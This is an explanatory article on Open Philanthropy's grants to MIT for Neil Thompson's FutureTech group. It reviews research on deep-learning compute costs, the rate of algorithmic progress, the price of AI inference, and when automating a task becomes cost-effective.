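# Open Philanthropy's grants to MIT for Neil Thompson's research on AI and computing trends

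## The four grants and the research group they paid for

Between November 2020 and January 2025, the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended four grants totaling $20,339,360 to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for Neil Thompson's research on trends in AI and computing and their effects. Thompson works at MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, and at its business school. He has a doctorate in business and public policy and master's degrees in computer science, statistics and economics. He studies what drives progress in computing and how the economy benefits from it. He used the largest grant to launch FutureTech, a research group at MIT.

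In this research, compute is the amount of calculation that goes into building or using an AI model, counted in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations such as an addition. Training is the process of adjusting a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model fits example data. Inference is running the trained model, which happens every time someone asks it something. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute.

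### From recommendation to payment

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving according to Wikipedia's *Good Ventures* article, investigates and recommends grants, but a separate legal entity usually awards the money. Most often that entity is Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, a former journalist. Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page explains that Good Ventures has no employees of its own and relies on Open Philanthropy's research. Tuna chairs the board that governs the staff who make the recommendations, and Moskovitz also sits on it, so in practice a recommendation decides whether a grant is made.

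| Date | Amount | Term | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | $550,688 | None stated | Three projects on algorithms, machine-learning data and costs |
| March 2022 | $13,277,348 | Four years | Hiring staff and expanding Thompson's lab |
| July 2023 | $2,911,324 | Four years | Thompson's research, without further detail |
| January 2025 | $3,600,000 (a "gift") | None stated | Thompson's research, without further detail |

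Good Ventures' record, *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research*, lists the first award at $275,344. The award later doubled, and Open Philanthropy updated its figure to $550,688 in October 2021. The 2022 grant makes up about two thirds of the total, and its four-year term ended around March 2026. The 2023 grant should last until about the middle of 2027. Open Philanthropy's list of awards to MIT showed no fifth grant for Thompson as of November 2025.

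Open Philanthropy listed specific projects only for the first grant. The three projects were to study how better algorithms affect economic growth, to gather data on the performance and compute use of machine-learning methods, and to estimate cost models for deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Data on performance and compute show how much calculation a given result takes, a cost model converts that calculation into dollars, and a measure of algorithmic improvement shows how quickly the cost falls.

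Open Philanthropy published almost nothing about why it wanted this research. Luke Muehlhauser investigated the first grant and reviewed the public page about it, but he did not write the page. The second grant was 24 times as large, and Open Philanthropy described it in three sentences, including one about Thompson's plans to hire new staff and expand his lab. The 2023 entry is shorter still, and the main change in the 2025 entry is the word "gift" in place of "grant".

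All four grants fall under Open Philanthropy's focus area of "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", but the grant entries don't explain how measuring computing trends would reduce those risks. A plausible reason, though not one the entries give, is that anyone preparing for dangerous AI systems would want to know when such systems will become affordable, and for whom. That still wouldn't explain why the work warranted $13 million rather than a much smaller amount.

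### FutureTech

MIT presented the same money as a grant for economics. According to MIT CSAIL's *Thompson receives grant, launches FutureTech Research Project*, Good Ventures gave the $13 million on Open Philanthropy's advice, and Thompson would use it for "an interdisciplinary effort to analyze how progress in computing creates economic growth". The only risks mentioned in the announcement are risks to economic growth. MIT CSAIL traces the project to Thompson's work on Moore's law, the 1965 prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year or two. Chipmakers are now close to the physical and economic limits of shrinking transistors. Thompson had argued that cheaper computing was central to progress in machine learning, weather forecasting, oil exploration and protein folding, so the end of the trend would matter well beyond the chip industry.

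The group began with the Workshop on the Computational Foundations of Prosperity on September 30 and October 1, 2022. The workshop was meant to bring computer scientists, economists and management scholars into one community with a common research agenda, and the group planned further seminars and conferences. MIT FutureTech now describes its mission as finding out how computing and AI are advancing and what this means for science and prosperity. It especially emphasizes measuring how fast new capabilities emerge. Its members also advise governments and industry, including through panels of the US National Academies.

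How much FutureTech owes its existence to these grants is less clear than the launch announcement suggests. A 2026 staff profile, MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Neil Thompson*, dates the group's founding to 2019, before any of the awards. It reports more than $25 million in funding and more than 110 researchers, which would make FutureTech one of the largest research groups at MIT. If the $25 million includes all four awards, they account for at most about four fifths of it. FutureTech has called itself one of Open Philanthropy's ten largest grantees in global catastrophic risk and AI governance. So some form of the group existed before 2022, but probably not on this scale.

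The remaining money comes from the National Science Foundation, Accenture, IBM, the MIT-Air Force AI Accelerator and MIT Lincoln Laboratory. A paper by FutureTech researchers may therefore have had a different sponsor. The best evidence of whether the grants supported a paper is its funding statement, where researchers name their funders. If Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures is listed there, the paper counts as a product of the grants. Otherwise, the most one can say is that the grants helped keep the group going while its members wrote it.

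### The paper that came before the grants

Thompson's best-known work on AI, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020), does not acknowledge Open Philanthropy. It came out in July 2020, four months before the first award, and its acknowledgements listed MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy and the Korean government. Thompson and colleagues revised it in July 2022, after two awards had been made, and added the US Air Force Research Laboratory to the acknowledgements but not Open Philanthropy. This is a little surprising, since the revision enlarged the kind of dataset that was listed as a project in the first grant. The paper is still the best guide to what Open Philanthropy thought it was funding, because it already combines data on performance, data on compute and a cost estimate.

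It begins with a piece of theory. Statistical theory says that a model's typical error can in general shrink no faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. To cut the error by a factor of k, one therefore needs at least k² times as many examples. Deep-learning models also tend to have more parameters than examples, so the number of parameters has to grow by k² as well. Training cost rises with the number of examples multiplied by the number of parameters:

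compute ∝ k² × k² = k⁴

A tenfold improvement then takes at least 10,000 times the compute.

Extra compute makes it possible to use more flexible models, and Thompson and colleagues simulated a simple case to show the tradeoff. Only ten of the 1,000 candidate variables in their simulation mattered. A model restricted to those ten needed 15 observations to reach a certain accuracy, while a model with all 1,000 needed 1,500. Regularization, a technique that discourages a model from relying on useless variables, cut the 1,500 observations to 175 but reduced computation much less. A small model built on expert advice learns quickly and with little computation, but it stops improving if the experts have left out something important. The large, flexible model doesn't have this limit, so it eventually performs better, but it needs more data and computation to do so.

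They reviewed 1,058 papers on five tasks, including image classification, question answering and machine translation, to see how much computation better performance takes in practice. Of 166 models tested on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, only 62 had usable figures for the computation in a single pass through the network. Across these models, compute rose with about the ninth power of performance rather than the fourth, so halving the error rate took 2⁹, or roughly 500, times the compute. The 95% confidence interval ran from the 7th power to nearly the 14th, so the same halving could take from about 130 to 15,000 times the compute. Compute explained 43% of the variation in performance. For object detection, translation and the recognition of names in text, the fitted power was around 50, which is hard to take literally.

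Thompson and colleagues then extended the curve. The best ImageNet model at the time had an error rate of 11.5%. They estimated that training a model to reach 5% would cost about $100 billion, and that reaching 1% would cost 10²⁰ dollars, about a million times the world's annual output. They did not expect anybody to pay this. They argued that deep learning on its current course was becoming "economically, technically, and environmentally unsustainable", so researchers would have to find far more efficient methods or progress would slow. *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2021), a popular version of the work, added that training the 5% model would release as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month.

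The dollar figures are less reliable than the general direction. Thompson and colleagues also fitted an exponential curve, which matched the data about as well, and on that curve the 5% model would cost 10¹⁹ dollars. The two curves' cost estimates for that model differ by a factor of a hundred million.

### Gwern's objection, and how the warning has fared

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern criticized the paper within days of its release. In a comment on the Alignment Forum post *Preprint The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, he found it "amazing" that anyone would estimate how performance scales with compute and skip the experiments designed to measure this. In these experiments, researchers train one type of model at many sizes and record how the error falls. The result is a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its training data and therefore its compute.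 Thompson and colleagues had instead collected "random datapoints from the overall literature", where papers differ in many ways besides compute. Gwern also dismissed the carbon estimates, partly because large models may replace work that emits more carbon.

He was right about the missing literature. The 2020 bibliography omits the scaling experiments that Hestness and colleagues published in 2017 and the scaling laws for language models that Kaplan and colleagues published in January 2020. The 2022 bibliography includes both. The revision also has a section defending its different approach. Thompson and colleagues argue that an experiment on one type of model misses whatever other researchers invent in the meantime, and that it can also mislead. In their hypothetical example, a model becomes useless if it is trained with one FLOP less. On a graph it would seem to scale very well, because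 a tiny increase in compute brings an enormous gain, but really it just breaks when made smaller. Their real example is NASNet, a family of image models. Its published scaling trend implies that a version with the compute of one of the largest vision models would beat the best existing system by more than two percentage points, but no such NASNet had appeared.

Gwern was not impressed. The argument is fair for image models, though, and the two methods answer different questions. A company deciding whether to train a bigger version of its own model needs the controlled experiment, but the survey is better for studying how a whole field has progressed. The survey's greater weakness is that it excludes generative language models, on which developers were about to spend the most, because Thompson and colleagues kept to benchmarks with exact right and wrong answers.

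The revised numbers show that the forecast was shaky even for ImageNet. With 1,527 papers, the fitted power for ImageNet rose to about 12, which made compute look even more important. Yet the estimated cost of reaching 5% error fell from $100 billion to about $1 billion, for 567 times more compute than the best models of the day, which had by then reached 9%. In a 2024 talk, Thompson's co-author Gabriel Manso expected the trend to reach 5% in 2026, rather than in 2025 as the 2021 article had projected (Gill 2024, in *CCC @ AAAS*). Training a model to 3% error, rather than 5%, was now expected to produce as much carbon emissions as New York does in a month.

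The central warning, that cost would soon hold AI back, has so far turned out wrong. In 2021 Thompson and colleagues cited OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as a sign of strain, because it had cost more than $4 million to train and its developers left a known mistake in place when retraining proved too expensive. Three years later Manso described training costs heading toward tens of billions of dollars. Developers kept paying and the models kept getting better. Gwern had already concluded in 2022, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, that his bet on ever larger models was holding up. The claim that progress depends on rapidly growing compute has proved much more accurate, and so has the worry Manso drew from it, that only a handful of very large companies would be able to compete.

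The paper's estimate of algorithmic progress later became important, though it appears there only as a robustness check. When Thompson and colleagues added a time trend to their ImageNet regression, they found that three years of better algorithms helped about as much as ten times the compute. At that pace, algorithmic progress alone would close a 567-fold gap in compute in a little over eight years. They were wary of relying on this estimate. They wrote in 2020 that better algorithms might mostly reduce the compute needed for existing results and do less for new records, and that finding them might itself take more compute.

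## How fast algorithms reduce the compute that AI needs

Thompson and colleagues' estimate for ImageNet implies that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result about every eleven months. Researchers at FutureTech and Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, later found a slightly faster pace for language models. FutureTech then ran experiments, partly funded by Open Philanthropy, which suggested that most of this apparent progress came from two changes and that only developers with a lot of compute got the full benefit.

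### Algorithms with exact answers

Thompson first studied ordinary algorithms, such as those that sort a list or find the shortest path through a network. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) went through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and sorted the algorithms into 113 families, one for each problem. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the input, n.

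One of the algorithm families finds the stretch of a list whose numbers have the largest sum. For a list of n numbers, the first solution, in 1977, took on the order of n³ steps. Better ones soon took n² and then n log n, and by 1982 the best took only n. For a list of a million numbers, going from n³ to n² cuts the number of steps by a factor of a million, and going from n³ to n cuts it by a factor of a trillion. This family stopped improving after 1982. Algorithms tend to improve in rare, large jumps, whereas hardware improved smoothly under Moore's law.

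| Size of the problem | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 18% | 6% |
| One million | 30% | 15% |
| One billion | 43% | 28% |

Sherry and Thompson summarize this by saying that 30–43% of algorithm families improved at least as much as hardware on "moderate-sized" problems, a term they apply even to a billion data points. Just under half the families barely improved, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. Problem size matters so much because an algorithm whose step count grows more slowly saves more steps on larger inputs. For algorithms that find the nearest match to a data point, the improvement was about 15 times on a hundred items and about four million times on a hundred million.

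The step counts leave out constant factors, so an algorithm with a lower count could still be slower in practice. Sherry and Thompson reconstructed fuller counts for 65% of the families and found almost no difference. Their study came out ten months after an Open Philanthropy grant that included a project on algorithms and economic growth, but they credit the Tides Foundation and MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy for funding, not Open Philanthropy.

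### A halving time for language models

Sherry and Thompson's method only works for problems with exact, guaranteed solutions, which rules out neural networks. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu, Thompson and six colleagues instead measured how much compute new methods save. If the old method needs twice the compute to match the new one, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 2.

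They started from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues had published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of a text. N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to data. Ho and colleagues then replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow with the publication year, Y, counted from a reference year, Y₀:

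N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀))  and  D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

So a newer model is treated like an older one with more parameters and data. α′ and β′ are the rates at which that advantage grows.

Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 language models with scores on three standard collections of text. About 231 had all the numbers the formula needs. The main analysis used at most three models per paper, which removed about 50 of these. The researchers compared some 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted the scores of models left out of the fit. They chose a version that omits E, which they could not estimate reliably from their data.

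The halving time follows from the fitted rates. Effective data doubles every ln 2/β′ years, which with their central estimates is about nine months. Effective parameters take nearly twelve years to double. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add up:

1/T_compute = 1/T_parameters + 1/T_data

The rounded estimates give a halving time of a little under nine months. Ho and colleagues refitted the formula to many random resamples of the data and got a median of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The split between parameters and data is unreliable because neither trend is statistically distinguishable from zero by itself. Only the combined rate is stable, and it became less certain in the version that Ho and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference, where the 90% interval runs from about 2 to 22 months.

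Extrapolating from 2014 to 2023, they estimated that better algorithms had improved performance by the same amount as a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Physical training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. Multiplying the two gives a 22-billion-fold rise in effective compute, and physical compute accounts for slightly under two thirds of that rise on a logarithmic scale. They also used Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added, and attributed 60–95% of the performance gains to compute scaling and 5–40% to algorithms.

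Ho and colleagues called the 22,000-fold figure a naive extrapolation. No gain in their dataset reached even 10,000-fold. They warned that recent innovations might do little for small models, and that older designs can be more efficient at small scale. They had no compelling evidence that modern methods could make an extremely small model perform like a much larger one.

Ho and colleagues thank many people for feedback but no funder, so the study can't be credited to the grants. Lukas Finnveden, the outside expert whom MIT CSAIL quoted praising the study, was a research fellow at Open Philanthropy and one of the people thanked.

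### Whitfill's objection

The formula assumes that every developer has equally good algorithms in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that some labs are clearly ahead of others, and that labs choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. If the labs with the best methods also use the most data, the formula attributes part of the effect of their methods to the data and understates algorithmic progress. If good methods let a lab use less data, the formula overstates progress. In a simulation where the true rate was 45% a year, a moderate positive correlation between the quality of a lab's methods and its data use lowered the estimate to 16.5%, and an equally strong negative correlation raised it to 93%.

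Whitfill could not tell whether the bias makes progress look too fast or too slow, but one comparison suggests too fast. In experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, the exponent β is about 0.37, while in Ho and colleagues' fit it is about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress has β in the denominator, so a value nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. If this were the only error, the halving time would be about six years rather than eight months.

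This probably doesn't fully explain the difference between the two exponents. Whitfill, who names no funder in the note, calls the estimate "first-pass" because the exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues had attributed the difference to the range of model sizes in their data. Still, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and gave a recalculated 95% interval of 1.5× to 64× a year around the original central estimate of 3×.

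Whitfill's suggested remedy was to run experiments, where researchers decide for themselves which algorithm gets how much compute.

### Looking for the 22,000-fold gain

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran such experiments at FutureTech under Thompson's supervision and reported them in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The figures here come from the paper's latest revision. The paper credits Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures for funding, which makes it a product of the grants. Fogelson and another author, Ana Trišović, also received funding from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Microsoft.

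The largest change they studied was the move from the LSTM to the transformer. An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, reads text one piece at a time and keeps a running memory. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, compares all the pieces of a passage with one another at once. Google researchers introduced it in 2017.

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. In each one, they replaced a single component of the model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. The best modern way of keeping the numbers inside the network in a stable range reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87 compared with an older one. A newer way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function by a factor of 1.17. Different schedules for adjusting the learning rate made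 less than 5% difference.

The gains also overlapped. Undoing four post-2017 changes together multiplied the compute needed by only 1.33, whereas multiplying their separate effects predicts 3.55. With the move from the LSTM included, the combined gain was 7.9× rather than the predicted 21.7×. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much of the progress since then came from the engine. Even after they added other researchers' estimates for changes they had not tested, the total at this scale stayed below 100×, far short of 22,000×.

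So they tested whether the gains grow with compute. They trained transformers of about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of about 1.6 to 20.5 million, and fitted a scaling law to each type. Above an assumed floor of 1.9, the loss fell as compute to the power −0.093 for transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs. Setting the two losses equal shows how the compute-equivalent gain depends on the transformer's compute, C:

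gain ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

Every tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. The advantage was 7.9× at a fairly high loss and 29× at a lower one, and the curves imply about 77× at the compute levels of 2017. This improvement is scale-dependent. By contrast, an early-style transformer had nearly the same exponent as a modern one, so later refinements helped about equally at every scale tested.

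The second scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divide compute between parameters and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most additional compute for more parameters. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow about equally, a result known as Chinchilla after their model. Following the earlier advice wasted little compute at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues had studied, but more as models grew. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from the correction using the published formulas rather than experiments.

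They then extended the curves to a typical 2023 training budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs and multiplied the gains:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

Moving from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla correction for a factor of 3.7. The smaller refinements and mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text, account for a factor of 2.6. Because the gains multiply, the way to compare them is by their base-10 logarithms, which are 2.55, 0.57 and 0.41. The first two make up 88% of the sum.

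At 10¹⁶ training FLOPs, the same decade of algorithmic progress improved efficiency only about 20×, less than the 32× Gundlach and colleagues assume for Moore's law over ten years.

### Progress compared with what?

With scale-dependent improvements, the measured rate of progress also depends on which older algorithm is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last and otherwise identical. The models' compute-equivalent gain over LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, while their gain over dense transformers, which use the whole network for every piece of text, stays at 2×.

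In this example, the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows, and measuring against LSTMs counts the widening gap as new algorithmic progress even though nobody has invented anything. A steady eight-month halving time could therefore partly reflect growth in compute rather than a steady supply of new ideas. A forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), goes further and calls the eight-month figure mostly an artifact of the method, though its author claims no expertise in the subject.

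Data on existing models can't easily show how fast algorithms reduce the compute that AI needs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried two direct ways of estimating algorithmic progress and got very wide ranges. It had too few suitable models to test whether that progress depends on scale.

### How much the extrapolation can support

The experiments were very small, with final runs that took three days on eight graphics processors, so the conclusion about 2023 depends on extending the curves by several orders of magnitude. Ho described this as "heroically extrapolating". If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves anchored at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the total could be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×. The two large changes account for most of the progress across that range, so their share is more reliable than the total. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*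 (2026) treats the bias toward large scales as conclusively shown. That seems close to right for the direction of the effect, but its size is still very uncertain.

The comparison with LSTMs is another weak point. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers well but have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap.

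Gundlach and colleagues may instead have underestimated the gain from mixture-of-experts. They took their 2× figure from other papers and assumed it didn't change with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two other studies that estimate gains of 7× and 20×, both growing with compute. If those estimates are right, scale dependence matters even more than Gundlach and colleagues concluded.

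Gundlach and colleagues account for 3,360× of a target of 22,000×. They suggest the remaining 6.5× could come from better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, many small innovations or errors in the exponents. But they date the 22,000× from 2012, whereas Ho and colleagues counted from 2014, the year of the earliest model whose training compute they knew. Gundlach and colleagues' own total covers eleven years. At the 2.83× a year they quote for the earlier study, progress over eleven years would compound to about 93,000×, leaving a gap of about 28×. Given the uncertainty in both studies, this doesn't refute the explanation, but the two totals match less well than the paper suggests.

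### The role of data

Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same collection of web text, so their experiments could not detect any benefit from better data. Ho and colleagues could not isolate that benefit either, because a cleaner dataset has the same effect in their formula as an algorithm that learns more from each example. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, had already argued that data was the main source of the gains.

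Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this with public model recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because loss on one text would not have been a fair comparison between models trained on different data. Better data had the same effect as using 12.0× the compute, while better recipes were equivalent to only 3.7×.

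This is partly consistent with the FutureTech result. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so Patel and Han's comparison starts after the switch to transformers, which Gundlach and colleagues consider the most important change. Both groups found modest gains from later changes to the model. They disagree more about data, since Gundlach and colleagues cite evidence that most historical web datasets are within about 3× of one another.

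Patel and Han describe the data and recipe gains as mostly independent because adding the two effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. Measured in compute, however, the gains overlap. Their combined improvement is 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, while multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 would give 44×.

Patel and Han also doubt that the 12.0× would hold for the largest models. Careful filtering helps a small model because it has little capacity to spare for low-quality text, but a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Much of the work on model design went into making huge training runs possible by keeping them stable and within memory limits, and an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOPs captures almost none of that benefit. They name no funder.

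## What AI costs to use, and when it is cheaper than a worker

The gains described so far concern training, but most firms never train their own models and instead pay for inference. Researchers at FutureTech have studied how quickly the price of inference falls, whether cheap models can match expensive ones, and when a firm would save money by giving a worker's task to AI. Of these studies, a 2026 survey of how well AI does text-based work has the clearest connection to the grants.

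### The price of a given score

AI companies usually charge by the token, a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes. The price per token can be misleading because newer models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which uses far more tokens. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore measured the cost of running a whole benchmark. They took token prices for April 2024 to October 2025 from archived copies of Artificial Analysis, a website that compares models, and multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's tests. Their samples ranged from 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, to 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

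To compare models with different scores, they fitted this formula:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. β₂ gives the rate at which the price of a fixed score changes. Gundlach and colleagues fitted the formula to the best-value models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

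| Benchmark | Yearly price fall, all best-value models | Open-weight models only | Open-weight models, after removing hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3× | 4.6× | 3.2× |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7× | 4.7× | 3.3× |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× | Too little data | Too little data |

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that prices fall overall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Part of this may come from companies accepting lower profits, so they looked separately at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these, so competition should already keep their price close to the cost of the hardware. Hardware of a given performance also gets about 30% cheaper each year. After adjusting for that, the price of open-weight models still falls by a factor of about 3 a year, which the researchers attribute to better algorithms.

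This factor is close to Ho and colleagues' estimate for training, but it is much less certain than that agreement makes it seem. Its 90% intervals run from about 1.4 to 8, and it depends on the choice of best-value models. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell only 1.2× a year, less than it would have from cheaper hardware alone. Gundlach and colleagues reply that many models are built for speed or for other tasks, and that a sensible customer buys the best value. That's reasonable, but it means the 3× applies to the best deals on the market, not to the typical model. The paper's acknowledgements name no funder.

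Running the newest models has not become cheaper, even though the price of matching last year's performance falls sharply each year. The average cost of running SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly flat, with some models costing thousands of dollars to test, and the cost of running GPQA-Diamond rose. Developers spent the savings, and sometimes more, on larger models and longer reasoning, so customers who always want the best model may save nothing.

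### Can a $1,000 model catch up?

If a given level of AI performance keeps getting cheaper, a developer with little money might eventually come close to the leaders. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a developer whose training budget stays at $1,000 with one whose budget starts at $1,000 and grows about 3.6× a year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4× a year and algorithms that improve 2.8× a year. Effective compute therefore grows about 3.9× a year for the developer with the fixed budget and about 14× for the one with the growing budget.

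Loss follows a scaling law:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is effective compute, and $1,000 buys about 10²⁰ FLOPs at the start. The gap between the two developers after t years is then

gap = 1070 × [(3.9^t × 10²⁰)^(−0.155) − (14^t × 10²⁰)^(−0.155)]

Both terms shrink toward zero, so the gap must eventually close. With these numbers it peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By year ten the large developer is spending about $340 million on a model. By year twenty it would have to spend over $100 trillion, which is impossible, but slower growth in spending would help the small developer catch up. With Kaplan and colleagues' older scaling law, the gap would peak after about ten years instead.

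The original model assumes that both developers gain equally from new algorithms. This is hard to reconcile with FutureTech's own experiments, where gains depended on scale and imply progress of only about 1.35× a year at 10¹⁶ FLOPs. If the small developer improved at that rate while the large one kept its 2.8×, the gap would peak at about 0.41 and still be 0.12 after twenty years. This scenario is too pessimistic, because $1,000 buys much more than 10¹⁶ FLOPs and the small developer's compute keeps growing. Still, it shows that convergence could take decades longer than the original model implies.

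*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, accepts that some gains depend on scale and that companies keep some methods secret. It argues that the small developer still catches up in the long run, as long as some progress reaches everyone. But it also shows that this result depends on the measure used. The gap always closes on a measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of correct answers. Without a ceiling, the gap closes only when the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

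In the $1,000 example, the difference in loss after twenty years is tiny, but the small model's avoidable loss is about 50 times the large model's, up from about 7 times after ten years. This would hardly matter to someone who needs a short answer to be right 99% of the time, but it would matter a great deal to someone who wants an AI to work alone through thousands of steps, because each step is another chance to fail. Fogelson and colleagues give chess as an example of a task where the difference hardly matters, since a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, even though the best chess programs may keep improving forever.

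The evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had been closing in on the best models on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. That supports a weaker claim, since a customer can buy cheap access to a model that someone else spent heavily to train. To compare training compute, they had to use the number of parameters as a rough substitute, and on that measure the gap looked constant or growing. They also say their argument may fail for models trained on their own output or by trial and error, and in direct competition, where a small advantage can decide who wins. They name no funder, and the follow-up's closing statements don't mention its funding.

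### When a vision system pays for itself

AI can fall in price and still cost a firm more than its workers. Most earlier research on jobs measured AI exposure, the share of tasks that AI could technically do, regardless of cost. In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Svanberg, Li and colleagues also estimated the cost of using computer vision, which is software that interprets images. They identified 420 vision tasks in a US government database of occupations, including inspecting products for damage and reading medical scans. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate a worker needs to be, then used a scaling law to estimate how much training data a system would need to match that accuracy.

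For each task and size of firm, they compared two costs over an assumed five-year life:

system cost = building + data + training + maintenance + retraining + running

labor cost = pay and benefits × share of the job spent on the task × number of workers

In the researchers' model, a firm automates only if using AI would cost less in total than paying workers to do the same work. They discounted future costs by 5% a year and assumed that compute would get 22% cheaper annually.

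Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients makes up about 6% of their work, so automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year in wages. The researchers put the engineering cost of a system at $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain, so maintenance alone would cost about 17 times what the bakery saves. Under their assumptions, a firm would need roughly 150 bakers to cover the engineering cost, counting benefits as well as wages but excluding data and compute.

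Across the economy, the vision tasks worth automating at the costs of the time accounted for only 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks. All vision tasks together made up 1.6% of US labor compensation outside farming, so those worth automating made up about 0.4%.

The engineering figures come from a single case study of a project to forecast time series, not a vision system, but the result doesn't seem to depend closely on them. Changing the cost assumptions one at a time never raised the share above 33%. Even with free data, free compute and a tiny engineering team, it reached only 49%, because so many workers do a given task in small firms or for a small part of the day. However, for the tasks that needed more than 95% accuracy, about 40% of the total, Svanberg and colleagues had to extend their cost curve beyond the data.

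Sharing a system made a much bigger difference. If one system could do a task for every firm in the country, it would be worth automating tasks that account for 88% of the wages. Svanberg and colleagues doubted this would happen soon, because firms are slow to change suppliers and reluctant to share data. In Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, Thompson and two co-authors predicted an initial burst of automation where it already pays, followed by a slower phase that depends on new business models or large cost reductions. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab funded *Beyond AI Exposure*, and one of the paper's authors worked at IBM. Open Philanthropy does not appear in the funding statement.

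Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Scale*, built these fixed costs into a model of the whole economy. They ran an experiment to estimate how the cost of adapting a vision model rises with the accuracy required, and calibrated the economic model to US data for 2023. They project that 23% of firms, with 60% of employment, will use computer vision by 2035. This figure is unrelated to the 23% of wages in the earlier study. On average, adopting firms would have about five times as many workers as the others. The scale at which firms perform a task accounts for about 63% of the variation in AI's cost advantage between tasks, down from roughly three quarters in a March 2026 draft.

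As AI gets cheaper, firms can at first replace labor easily, so labor's share of income falls. Later the remaining work is harder to replace, and labor's share recovers. In the March draft, real wages rise throughout and output is about 7% higher by 2075. That is a modest gain for half a century, but it comes from computer vision alone. The paper's abstract does not mention any funder.

### Why language models change the calculation

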